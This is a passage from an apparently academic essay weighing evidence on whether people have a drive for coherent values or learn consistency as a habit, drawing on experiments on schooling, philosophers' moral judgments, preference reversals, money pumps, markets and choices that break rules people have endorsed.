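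Most of the improvement therefore came before age 11. School might have caused it, but children's memory and attention also develop in those years, and many gain experience of buying things. Later education made little difference on this test, though the test was easy and offered only a few choices.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in Malawi by Hyuncheol Bryant Kim, Syngjoo Choi, Booyuel Kim and Cristian Pop-Eleches. They followed 2,812 girls in ninth and tenth grade at 33 public schools, according to *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, a summary by the randomized-trial research network J-PAL. In 2012 they randomly selected some classrooms, paid the girls' school fees for a year and gave them cash stipends, about $70 per girl in total. Four years later, the girls divided money between options with different risks and between earlier and later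 payments.

The girls' scores show how far their choices were from passing GARP. The usual index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect pass (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*). A score of 0.95 means the choices fit a stable ranking if we ignore any alternative less than 5% cheaper than what the person chose. The fruit shopper who twice paid 10 when the other basket cost 8 would score 0.80, because her contradiction disappears only if we ignore savings of up to 20%.

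Ninth graders in the program scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the comparison group on risk and 3.1 points higher on timing. J-PAL describes the gain on risk as 4%, which implies that the comparison group averaged about 0.82, close to the fruit shopper's score. Tenth graders didn't improve. The program had also helped ninth graders' education more than tenth graders', making ninth graders 8.3 points less likely to drop out and 14.1 points more likely to pass a national exam. *Can Financial Education Support Increase Economic Rationality?*, an earlier conference paper on 2,424 of the students, found that the gain in consistency remained after adjusting for cognitive ability, preferences and personality. J-PAL says such factors explain about a third of the gain.

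The random assignment makes it likely that the program caused the gain, but schooling may not have been the only reason. If consistency had improved only among the 14.1% of ninth graders who passed the exam because of the program, each of them would have had to gain about 23 points to raise the whole group's average by 3.3 points. That is more than the distance from the comparison group's average to a perfect score, so many girls who would have passed anyway must have improved as well. They may have learned more because they missed fewer days of school, or the stipends may have helped in some other way. Across both grades, the program didn't increase the total years the girls spent in school.

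Education had no such effect in England. In 1972 the government raised the minimum school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for anyone born after September 1, 1957. A child born one day earlier could still leave at 15, so the rule separated otherwise similar people by their date of birth (*No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*). Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019), in *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, surveyed 2,700 people born within three years of the cutoff and had them make 25 risky choices with real money at stake. The reform had raised participants' qualifications and incomes, but Banks and colleagues found no effect on the quality of participants' decisions.

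Both results could be correct. The English reform could directly affect only pupils who would otherwise have left at 15. Suppose they made up a third of each year group and each gained 3 points. The average would rise by 1 point. With 1,350 people on each side of the cutoff and individual scores that typically varied by 15 points, a study would miss a difference that small more often than not. The one-third and the 15 points are invented. An effect could also have faded, since Banks and colleagues tested people decades after they left school, while Kim and colleagues tested the girls after four years. And an extra year may have taught English pupils little about such decisions if they had already reached the level at which Harbaugh and colleagues saw improvement slow.

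The learned-heuristic account is consistent with these explanations but doesn't predict them. On this account, people learn to systematize if someone rewards them for it, and neither study recorded what teachers rewarded. A few weeks of writing essays about general principles might strengthen the habit much more than a year of copying from a blackboard.

Surveys that simply compare people by education also give mixed results. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) measured how closely choices fit expected utility, a theory on which people value a gamble by weighting each outcome's value by its probability. More educated people fit the theory significantly better in only one of three survey samples. *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites* (Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues, 2023) compared elite students in the United States and Africa. Most students in both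 groups made choices that roughly fit a stable ranking, though the Americans were substantially more consistent. This gap was much smaller than the gap on a standard test of cognitive ability.

A higher score in one setting may also be a poor guide to how consistent a person is elsewhere. Chen and colleagues compared the supermarket purchases of 1,055 people in southern China with their choices in an experiment on risk. People who bought meat and vegetables consistently over two years were no more consistent in the experiment. When another 302 customers made experimental choices about risk, food and sharing money, their scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may consist of several skills. They found that practice during the experiment, simple rules of thumb and cognitive ability affected the experimental scores, while the season,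 discounts and shopping experience affected the supermarket scores. The girls in Malawi may therefore have become better at dividing money in an experiment without becoming more consistent at the market.

### Professional philosophers

Few people are rewarded more for systematizing than academic philosophers, who build careers on finding principles that cover many cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to more than 300 philosophers with graduate degrees, and to other academics and people outside universities. The dilemmas included the lever and pushing versions of the trolley problem. People were more likely to judge pulling the lever and pushing someone onto the tracks alike if they read about pushing first. The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

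Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The philosophers' opinions of such principles also depended on which cases they had read first.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers added a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some participants read the possible responses described in terms of lives saved, and others read them in terms of deaths. The wording affected philosophers as much as other academics. Making participants pause and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects of wording or order. These effects were no weaker among people who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable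 opinion about it.

If a philosopher had organized her values around the doctrine of double effect, she could apply it to either trolley case first and reach the same conclusions. At least some of the philosophers seem to have judged the cases first and then endorsed a principle to match. Both accounts can explain why their opinions fit together for the moment. Someone with a coherence drive would want her principle to agree with the judgments she had just made, and someone with a learned habit might do the same because it had earned good marks in seminars. But many of these philosophers had known the trolley cases for years. If they had a strong drive, they should have settled on an answer by then, whereas a habit of producing a suitable principle on request could leave them as changeable as before.

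The average would shift even if the order changed the answers of only one philosopher in five, so the results don't show that it affects every philosopher. The studies also don't show what training does, because people who already like principles may be more likely to become philosophers. A better study would test students before and after a philosophy degree and compare them with similar students who applied for the course but weren't admitted.

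### Training the skill without the motive

Schooling and culture could affect how much people systematize even if the drive for coherence is universal. Everyone may be born with the drive, while only some people learn the skill of finding principles. Someone who measured only how often people found a principle might then wrongly conclude that schooling had made them want coherence.

Haidt's interviews don't quite fit this reply. Failing to find a general reason should frustrate people who want one but lack the skill to find it. Haidt and colleagues saw some participants struggle to justify strong convictions. But the adults who stared at Haidt outside the McDonald's seemed to think no reason was necessary, which suggests they weren't looking for one.

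This still isn't strong evidence against a drive, because Haidt's question didn't confront them with a conflict. A man can be certain that it's wrong to eat a dog, have no idea why, and hold no value that conflicts with that belief. A coherence drive as defined here is a motive to remove conflicts, and he may have none to remove. Asking him why he eats pigs would be a better test.

The philosophers are harder for the defender to explain, because they have plenty of skill and the trolley cases do set their values against each other. If their motive were also strong, their principles should be more stable. The defender's best answer is probably Ngo's point that people weigh simplicity against the values they already have. A philosopher may badly want a single principle and still be unable to accept that pushing a man to his death is like pulling a lever. If the two considerations are almost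 equally strong for her, the order in which she reads the cases could change her answer.

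## Do penalties for inconsistency create consistency, and does it spread?

People systematize some of their values much more than others. Ngo pointed out that they look for principles in morality but rarely in their taste in food. Someone who likes olives and hates anchovies doesn't usually look for a principle that justifies both, but may well wonder how they can oppose one war and support another.

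A defender of the coherence drive can answer that food choices leave the drive little to resolve. The man can eat olives today and ice cream tomorrow, and a bad choice spoils only one lunch. Moral rules often conflict over the same act, as the woman with the novelist friend found. On this reading, the drive is general but acts only where values clash or the stakes are high. The learned-heuristic account attributes the difference to what other people demand. Friends ask why someone lied, and think less of her if her reason would condemn something she did last week, but nobody asks her to make her tastes in food consistent.

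These explanations are hard to separate because people mostly have to justify themselves when a conflict affects someone else. It would help to study people who face serious conflicts but seldom have to give reasons, or the reverse. A restaurant critic has to defend her tastes in print every week, so a habit could lead her to develop principles about food even if her tastes conflict no more often than her readers' do. Voters are a larger group to study. They face high stakes and frequent conflicts, since many want both lower taxes and better schools, but most never have to defend their opinions as a whole.

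### Political opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse compared a national sample of Americans with 1958 congressional candidates to see how well a person's opinion on one issue predicted their opinion on another. The average correlation between opinions on different domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Only about 2.5% of the public clearly judged parties and candidates by an abstract idea such as liberalism or conservatism. When interviewers asked people the same questions two years apart, about 65% took the same side of an issue both times, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

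This is roughly what we would expect if consistency were a learned habit, since reporters and rivals punish candidates who contradict themselves. But the public's answers aren't good evidence against a drive for coherence. Converse thought that many people had no real opinion on the issues and made up an answer for the interviewer, and someone who has never thought about public housing has no conflict to resolve. The candidates' answers aren't good evidence of systematizing, either. Converse argued that people largely learn from others which opinions belong together, so a candidate may have picked up the idea that low taxes go with a large army without deriving either from a principle.

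Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder replied in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that single survey questions are too imprecise to show how orderly people's opinions are. In a made-up example, people's real opinions on two topics are correlated at 0.5, but only 40% of the variation in answers to any one question reflects real opinion. The answers to one question on each topic will then be correlated at only 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Averaging ten questions on each topic raises the share that reflects real opinion to 87%, and the correlation to about 0.43. When Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged many real survey questions, they found that the public's opinions were much more stable and orderly than Converse had found.

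Their result weakens the claim that most people's political views are incoherent. It doesn't fully explain the gap between candidates and the public, because the candidates also answered single questions, though perhaps more carefully. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney found that people hold stable views mainly when they both know which positions go together ideologically and agree with their own party. That fits the idea that people learn political consistency from others, but people who care about politics may also be more likely to have both this knowledge and stable views.

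### Taking money from inconsistent people

Surveys can't show whether candidates became consistent because they had been penalized for inconsistency, but experimenters can impose the penalties themselves. Several have done so using preference reversals, in which a person chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other.

A typical experiment offers a safer bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 1 chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50. On average, the safer bet is worth $3.86 and the long shot $3.85. A preference reversal occurs when someone prefers one bet but puts a higher price on the other. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, a review of this research, describes how Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien used a money pump in 1985 to turn these reversals into losses. A woman who prefers the safer bet,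 but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $5, would buy the long shot for $5, swap it for the safer bet and sell that for $3, losing $2.

She can stop this from happening again by lowering her price for the long shot to $3, raising her price for the safer bet to $5, or deciding that she prefers the long shot after all. Any of these would make her answers consistent, and the experimenter doesn't care which she chooses.

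Ordinary payment doesn't have the same effect. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit psychologists' findings on preference reversal, partly by giving people a reason to answer carefully. They paid some participants a flat $7 and let others play or sell the bets for real money. Among people who chose the safer bet, 56% of the flat-fee group and 70% of the real-money group priced the long shot higher. The real-money group had an incentive to answer carefully, but they lost nothing by contradicting themselves.

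People may be more consistent when larger sums are at stake. In 1994 the economist Peter Bohm asked people to choose between receiving 1,000 Swedish kronor (about $200) in three months and 1,200 in fifteen months, and to say what they would pay for each. When the payments were imaginary, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier one were willing to pay more for the later one. Among 32 finance students who bid in a real auction, the figure was 15%, though no one had penalized them for being inconsistent. The students might have a drive for consistency that acts only when the stakes are high, or they may just have thought harder about what the payments were worth to them. Braga notes that it isn't clear whether real money was enough to produce this result or whether their financial training was also necessary.

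Berg and colleagues had participants go through six pairs of bets twice. After the first run, they took money from one group by exploiting inconsistencies in its choices, but did not do this to the other group.

| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap in a reversal, first run | Average price gap in a reversal, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
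| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by a third among people who had lost money and by about a tenth among the others. Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after someone exploits them. But the two groups ended with almost the same rate of reversals. The group that lost money had started with a higher rate, which may have been partly chance, since no one had lost money yet during the first run. If so, some of the later fall would have happened anyway. The contradictions also became smaller in both groups, by 46% among people who had lost money and 29% among the others.

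Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used a harsher version in 1990. They told participants that they would have to make any trade that followed from their answers, then used such trades to take money from them repeatedly on the same pair of bets until they stopped contradicting themselves. Of 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair and stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of losses. Five of them reversed on the second pair and none on the third.

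This looks like a lesson that people learn quickly and then remember, but people who hadn't lost money reversed about as rarely on the second pair. Of the 54 who had been consistent on the first pair and so had lost nothing, 11 (20%) reversed on the second, compared with 17% of those who had lost money. By the third pair, 40 people had lost money at some point, and 1 of them reversed, compared with 6 of the 43 who had never lost any. A gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in nine. But the people who had never lost money had already been consistent twice, so they were probably less prone to reversals to begin with. If so, the comparison understates the effect of the penalty.

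Braga's more basic objection is that Chu and Chu never let anyone play the bets, so participants had no reason to think about which bet they would enjoy having. They could protect their money by giving any consistent set of answers. For example, a man who priced the bet he had chosen at $4 and the other at $3 would have protected his money even if he had picked both numbers at random.

### From money to grizzly bears

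The second and third pairs in that experiment carried the same penalty as the first. If people are consistent only to keep their money, they should go back to contradicting themselves when doing so loses them no money. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested this by adding hypothetical gambles that nobody could exploit. The prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, people who had lost money by reversing their preferences over ordinary gambles also became more consistent about the hypothetical ones.

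A wish to avoid losing money can't directly explain this, since the imaginary bears cost nothing. But in both tasks, a person chose between a safer gamble and a long shot and then put a price on each, so she could apply the lesson to the second task with little change.

People removed the contradictions mainly by lowering their prices for the long shots, rather than by changing which gamble they preferred. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman had already found in 1990 that these prices were the main source of the problem. They had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Someone might choose the safer bet but price it at $3 and the long shot at $5. Her prices imply that she would rather have the long shot than $4, but in 84% of cases like this, people took the money. Circular choices, with each option beating the next, made up only 10%.

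So most people's choices were reasonably consistent with each other, but the price they set for the long shot was out of line with those choices. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, similarly found that people are quite regular both when they choose and when they set prices, but that the two tasks seem to involve different mental processes. Someone who learns to lower her price is correcting a poor method of putting a dollar value on a gamble, and she still wants the same things, perhaps just as strongly.

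The woman with the novelist friend has a different problem. She cares about both honesty and kindness, and neither is a mistaken estimate of the other. If an experimenter fined her each time the two conflicted, she would have to give up some of one or the other, or describe what she says in a way that hides the conflict. Experiments on preference reversal show that penalties can make people's stated prices agree with their choices, but they provide much less evidence about whether a penalty could lead anyone to replace two values with a broader one.

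### Children at a sports card show

Money pumps are rare outside laboratories. Loomes and colleagues note that ordinary people encounter them mainly in confidence tricks, and protect themselves with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. Everyday buying and selling penalizes inconsistency more gently. A poor trader gets worse bargains than a good one, but no one shows her which two decisions contradicted each other.

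John List and Daniel Millimet tested whether this gentler experience makes people more consistent. In November 2000 they approached children and teenagers aged 6 to 18 at a shopping mall in the southern United States hosting a sports memorabilia show. Each participant took a GARP test of consistency modeled on Harbaugh and colleagues' experiment with juice boxes and bags of chips. Of the 219 who had never traded memorabilia, 110 then received about $25 worth of sports cards and the suggestion that dealers at the show would like to buy or trade for them. The hour of the visit determined who received cards. The following June, 73 of the 219 returned and repeated the test with gum and candy bars.

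Two of the 42 returning children who had received cards never traded them, and 8 of the 31 who hadn't received cards started trading anyway. List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, therefore calculated the smallest and largest effects compatible with the data, whatever those ten children would have done under the other assignment. If every child traded, the share whose consistency improved between the two tests would be between 6.4 and 36.9 percentage points higher than if none did. The share who passed the second test outright could be anywhere from 1.6 points lower to 29.0 points higher.

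The width of these ranges comes from the children who didn't follow their assignment, 2 of 42 in one group (5%) and 8 of 31 in the other (26%), which add up to about 31 points. A more common method gives single estimates by making stronger assumptions. It divides the difference between the two original groups by the extra share of children who traded because of the gift. That gave 23.1 points for improvement and 19.7 for passing outright.

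Neither range accounts for sampling error, which is large with only 73 children, or for the children who didn't return. Among children who had received cards, 38% returned, compared with 28% of the others. The second test took place at another card show, so it may have attracted the children who had taken to trading, who may already have been getting better at such decisions.

A companion paper, List and Millimet (2004), *The Market*, counts the violations. When the ten children who didn't follow their assignment are left out, those who had received cards committed about 1.9 fewer violations in June than in November, while the others hardly changed. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). Correcting statistically for those ten children gave much less precise results. Before anyone received a gift, 70% of the children who already traded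 sports cards passed the test, compared with about 30% of those who didn't. But children who choose to trade may also differ in other ways.

Despite these problems, this spread is more impressive than the one with the bears. The children traded sports cards and were tested on snacks seven months later, without any penalty for contradicting themselves. If the effect is real, they had learned something that wasn't specific to sports cards. It might have been a habit of making their choices fit together, or a habit of thinking about what they would have to give up. The second habit would improve their scores even if they had no interest in consistency.

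### Learning the price instead of the preference

Charles Plott has proposed that people have stable preferences and discover them through practice and feedback. On his view, preference reversals come from inexperience, and a good market removes them. A 1996 experiment he used as an example seems to support this. James Cox and David Grether had groups of five people offer bets for sale in repeated auctions, where the person with the lowest asking price sold the bet at the second-lowest price. Over five rounds with real money, the share of people who chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher fell from 75% to 28%.

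Loomes, Starmer and Sugden suggest a different explanation, which they call shaping. People who aren't sure what something is worth to them may move their prices toward the last market price, even though it contains no information about their own tastes. Suppose five sellers ask $2, $3, $5, $7 and $9 for a long-shot bet, and the second-lowest price, $3, becomes the market price. If each seller then moves halfway toward it, they will ask $2.50, $3, $4, $5 and $6 in the next round. The middle asking price drops from $5 to $4, and some preference reversals disappear, although nobody has learned anything about the bet.

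The same process would raise prices in a buying auction. If those five numbers were what people offered to pay, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, the market price would be $7. Moving halfway toward it would raise the middle bid from $5 to $6. Loomes and colleagues cite an experiment with coffee mugs that fits this pattern. In auctions with ten people, buyers raised their offers and sellers lowered their asking prices when the second-best bid set the price. When the ninth-best bid set it, both groups moved the opposite way. People who were discovering what a mug was worth to them should have moved in the same direction under both rules.

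To remove this bias, Loomes and colleagues ran auctions in which the middle bid set the price. Over six rounds, 175 students bought and sold two bets, and at the end they chose between them. The safer bet offered an 81% chance of £4 and the riskier one a 19% chance of £18. People usually demand more to sell something than they would pay for it. This gap narrowed with practice, which is consistent with both shaping and Plott's hypothesis. By the last round, the gap had also largely disappeared from the market prices. Shaping can't explain this, because the person who sets the price has already bid that amount. But preference reversals were about as common as before.

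| Number of students (of 175) | Selling, round 1 | Selling, round 6 | Buying, round 1 | Buying, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher | 10 | 19 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 59 | 61 | 49 | 53 |

Market experience can therefore remove one kind of inconsistency and leave another in place. One reason may be that people in a market learn to correct only the mistakes that lose them money. A student who would accept £4 for a bet but asks for £6 misses a good sale only if the market price is between the two. If the price is £3, she loses nothing, because she wouldn't have wanted to sell anyway. If people strongly wanted their choices and prices to agree, they wouldn't need to lose money before correcting them, and six rounds of thinking about the same two bets should have given them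 an opportunity.

A defender of the drive could reply that the students probably never noticed the contradiction, since they made their choice after the auctions were over and nobody showed them their earlier prices. This fair objection limits what any of these market experiments can show about motives, because people can't try to remove a conflict they don't know about.

In the experiment by Cox and Grether, practice also seems to have produced new contradictions. The usual reversals fell from 27 to 10 among the 36 choices of the safer bet. The opposite kind, in which people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safer bet, rose from 2 to 8 among the 24 choices of the long shot, or from 8% to 33%. Carelessness could explain the remaining reversals, because careless people should err in both directions about equally often. But Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer later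 argued, in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies – and creates new ones* (2009), that experience can do more than expose people's underlying preferences, and may replace the usual bias with an opposite one.

Braga had earlier suggested how this could happen. Four of the five sellers in each of Cox and Grether's auctions kept their bet and played it, and the long shots usually lost. Someone who has just watched a long shot lose several times in a row may go from pricing it too high to match her own choices to pricing it too low. If she were aiming for consistency, she would stop lowering the price once it agreed with her choice, but if losing had simply made long shots less attractive to her when she set a price, she could easily keep lowering it.

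### A habit or an awakened drive?

If people had learned a habit that transfers widely, we would expect consistency to spread from ordinary gambles to imaginary bears, as it did. But a drive for coherence could also produce this spread. A participant may have already wanted her preferences to fit together without realizing that they didn't. When the experimenter takes her $2, she sees the contradiction and starts to look for others.

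A later experiment by Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren, *Rationality crossovers* (2007), gives mixed evidence. According to Loomes and colleagues, people became more consistent even when the experimenters only explained money pumps with hypothetical examples and took nothing from them. This suggests that seeing the problem matters more than being punished for it, as we would expect if people had a drive for coherence, though they could also have taken the examples as advice about how to answer. Cherry and Shogren also found that people who had been through a money pump, real or hypothetical, later put lower prices on long shots that weren't paired with another bet. Since these unpaired bets left no contradiction to remove, people seem to have learned something about long shots, and that alone would be enough to reduce preference reversals over money or bears.

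Researchers could check this with gambles where lowering the price of the long shot would make a person's answers inconsistent. Suppose a man prefers the long shot and consistently prices it higher, at $4 against $3.50 for the safer bet. If losing money on other gambles has taught him to take a dollar off any long shot, he will price this one at $3, which contradicts his preference. If it has taught him to make his prices agree with his choices, he will leave the price at $4.

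Topics further from the penalized choices would better test the motive. An experimenter could take money from people by exploiting their inconsistent choices between gambles, then ask them about conflicts between their moral or political values, with no penalties or prices. An awakened drive for coherence should extend to those values if people notice the conflicts, but a very broad habit could too. The experimenter would therefore have to withdraw the penalty and keep people making decisions for months to see whether the effect faded. Adding a comparison group that saw its contradictions but lost nothing would show whether the money mattered.

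Nobody seems to have run this experiment in full. Chu and Chu tested people on new gambles in the same session, with the penalty still in force. Cherry and colleagues gave the second task the same form as the first but removed the penalty. List and Millimet waited seven months and changed the goods. Of the 40 children in their study who traded their gifts, 21 left the market once they had used up the gifts, which ended their rewards for consistency. In June these children had on average only 0.4 fewer violations than in November, while the 19 who went on trading had 3.6 fewer. We would expect this if a habit of consistency needed continued reward, but the children chose whether to continue, and those who were improving fastest may have had the most reason to stay.

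## What do people do when shown a conflict, and when too busy to notice one?

The students in the auctions may never have noticed that they contradicted themselves. A fairer test of a coherence drive would point out the conflict and leave people free to resolve or ignore it, as several experiments have done. Other experiments have occupied people's working memory, leaving them less able to notice a conflict or deal with it.

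### Breaking a rule one has endorsed

In Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage a pair of choices, and Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory. In a standard version, one of 100 numbered lottery tickets decides the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
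| First choice, riskier option | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, riskier option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people, including Savage, take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes. Under Savage's rule, those tickets shouldn't affect the decision, and without them the two choices are identical. Savage convinced himself that he had made an error, so he changed his mind about the second choice and kept the rule. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden analyze his reasoning in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Savage was defending his own theory, however, so he isn't a typical case.

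In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave 110 people, mostly undergraduates, a similar opportunity. They first asked which rules people wanted their choices to follow. Under transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C. The study showed each rule as a pattern of colored circles that could stand for any lotteries, so people had to judge the rule in general. If people adopted a rule, it would decide a choice that could determine their payment. Otherwise, they would make that choice themselves.

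People adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included control rules, each the opposite of a standard one, to check whether people would accept any rule they were offered. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer C to A. People adopted the control rules only 11% of the time.

Participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered them a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $10, and in a separate question added a 20% chance of $7, which is clearly worse than a 20% chance of $10. Some people chose the $6 lottery from the pair but the $10 lottery from the set of three, which broke a rule that an option nobody wants shouldn't affect the choice between the others. Adopting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. They broke the standard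 rules they had adopted 30% of the time and those they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each conflict on a screen, with the rule beside the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
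|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when a question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore options nobody wants | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore an outcome both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep the same preference when both lotteries are mixed with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
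| All standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All control rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, because people corrected their choices far more often than they gave up a standard rule. With the control rules, they more often gave up the rule.

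A coherence drive should make people resolve conflicts regardless of which commitment they have to give up. People changed something in 63% of their conflicts with standard rules and 67% of their conflicts with control rules, which fits this prediction. But they changed nothing in more than a third of the conflicts with standard rules, although they could have removed them with a few clicks. Tiredness may be part of the reason. People left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time a given rule was involved and 40% the last time, though that rise could be due to chance. In another version, which charged people $1 to make a decision themselves, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. Any wish to remove conflicts seems to have been so weak that a little effort outweighed it.

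The pooled results also hide large differences between rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data and compared each standard rule with its opposite. They found clear evidence of a preference for correcting choices with only two rules, transitivity and the rule about unwanted options. Too few people had adopted the opposite of the rule about repeated questions to allow a useful comparison.

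Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about unwanted options on 451 people online. On average, participants who had broken the rule after adopting it changed their choices to fit it in 21% of conflicts, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original experiment, the figures were 71% and 17%. Participants still favored the standard rule, but the gap shrank from 54 percentage points to 14. Some participants may not have understood the rules, since 51% adopted the one designed to be unappealing.

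Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but often can't recognize violations of complicated ones, even when someone points them out. Alternatively, people may care most about having a stable ranking. Someone who breaks transitivity doesn't have one, whereas someone who breaks Savage's rule may just give extra weight to certainty. But this doesn't explain why people so often kept a lottery with worse chances at every prize level. Hardly anyone would defend that choice, so the rule's difficulty seems the better explanation there.

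### Rejecting the rule

Some people keep breaking Savage's rule after hearing the case for it. Mongin (2019) describes a short series of experiments in the 1970s, inspired by Allais, that asked people for the reasons behind their choices and used those reasons to judge whether the choices were rational. In the best-known experiment of that period, *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices like Allais's. People who broke the rule then read Savage's argument for it, and people who followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the rule was still the most common pattern.

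The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but a later experiment with 147 people and real payments produced a similar result. About 41% of participants broke Savage's rule before reading the arguments and about 41% afterward, although many individuals had switched. Of the 60 who broke it at first, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who followed it at first, 33 broke it after reading Allais's, nearly all in the way he had defended.

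Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the standard rules look too attractive by presenting them beside absurd control rules. They dropped the control rules and used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the standard ones. One lottery offered a 42% chance of €9 and a 20% chance of €30. Another offered a 38% chance of €9 and the same chance of €30. The first has better odds, but the same random number decided both, and in 20% of cases the first would pay nothing while the second would pay €30. A person who hates regret might reasonably prefer the second.

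Herweg and colleagues let 237 people review all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that clearly fell into one of these groups were intentional.

These results challenge the view that everyone really wants to follow the standard rules, but they are weaker evidence against a coherence drive, because a person who rejects Savage's rule and goes on breaking it isn't contradicting herself. People who endorse a rule, see that they have broken it and do nothing are stronger evidence against such a drive. In Herweg and colleagues' experiment, at most 15.5% of all response patterns ended with someone endorsing a rule while still breaking it. That figure includes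 people who had adjusted some of their choices, so doing nothing about a conflict may have been rarer.

### Different answers to the same question

People may also contradict themselves on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015, published 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva asked participants the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, as in earlier experiments. Others came in a row, and participants were told that the questions would be repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva's *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022) reports that 71% of participants gave different answers at least once when the repetitions came in a row, which forgetfulness can't explain. They did so almost only when neither option was clearly better.

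One explanation is that people were hedging. If a question comes up twice and the experimenters pay for one of the two answers at random, someone who picks each lottery once has in effect tossed a coin between them. She might prefer that to committing to either one. On this reading, her answers conflict only if we assume she must prefer one of the lotteries.

In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney used an experiment to separate several explanations for why people mix options, and attributed most mixing to stochastic choice, in which a person's preference varies from moment to moment. Only a small share of choices reflected a taste for mixing or an inability to compare the options. If the same is true of repeated questions, most people who changed their answers weren't following a plan. But they still didn't make their answers agree, even though they had seen the question a moment earlier.

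This is hard to reconcile with Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding that 85% of people adopted a rule requiring the same choice every time. The participants were different, but the instructions may also help explain the gap. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to endorse consistency as a rule, then showed them where they had broken it. In the repeated-question experiment, nobody suggested that there was anything to correct. People may approve of consistency when someone brings it up but otherwise think little about it. That would fit a learned habit with a narrow trigger better than a standing drive.

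### A counterexample to a moral principle

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) describes a conflict within people's moral beliefs, which are closer than lotteries to the values people usually systematize. Participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, then faced a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority judged it wrong to do what the principle required. In the best-known dilemma of this kind, surgeons could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs.

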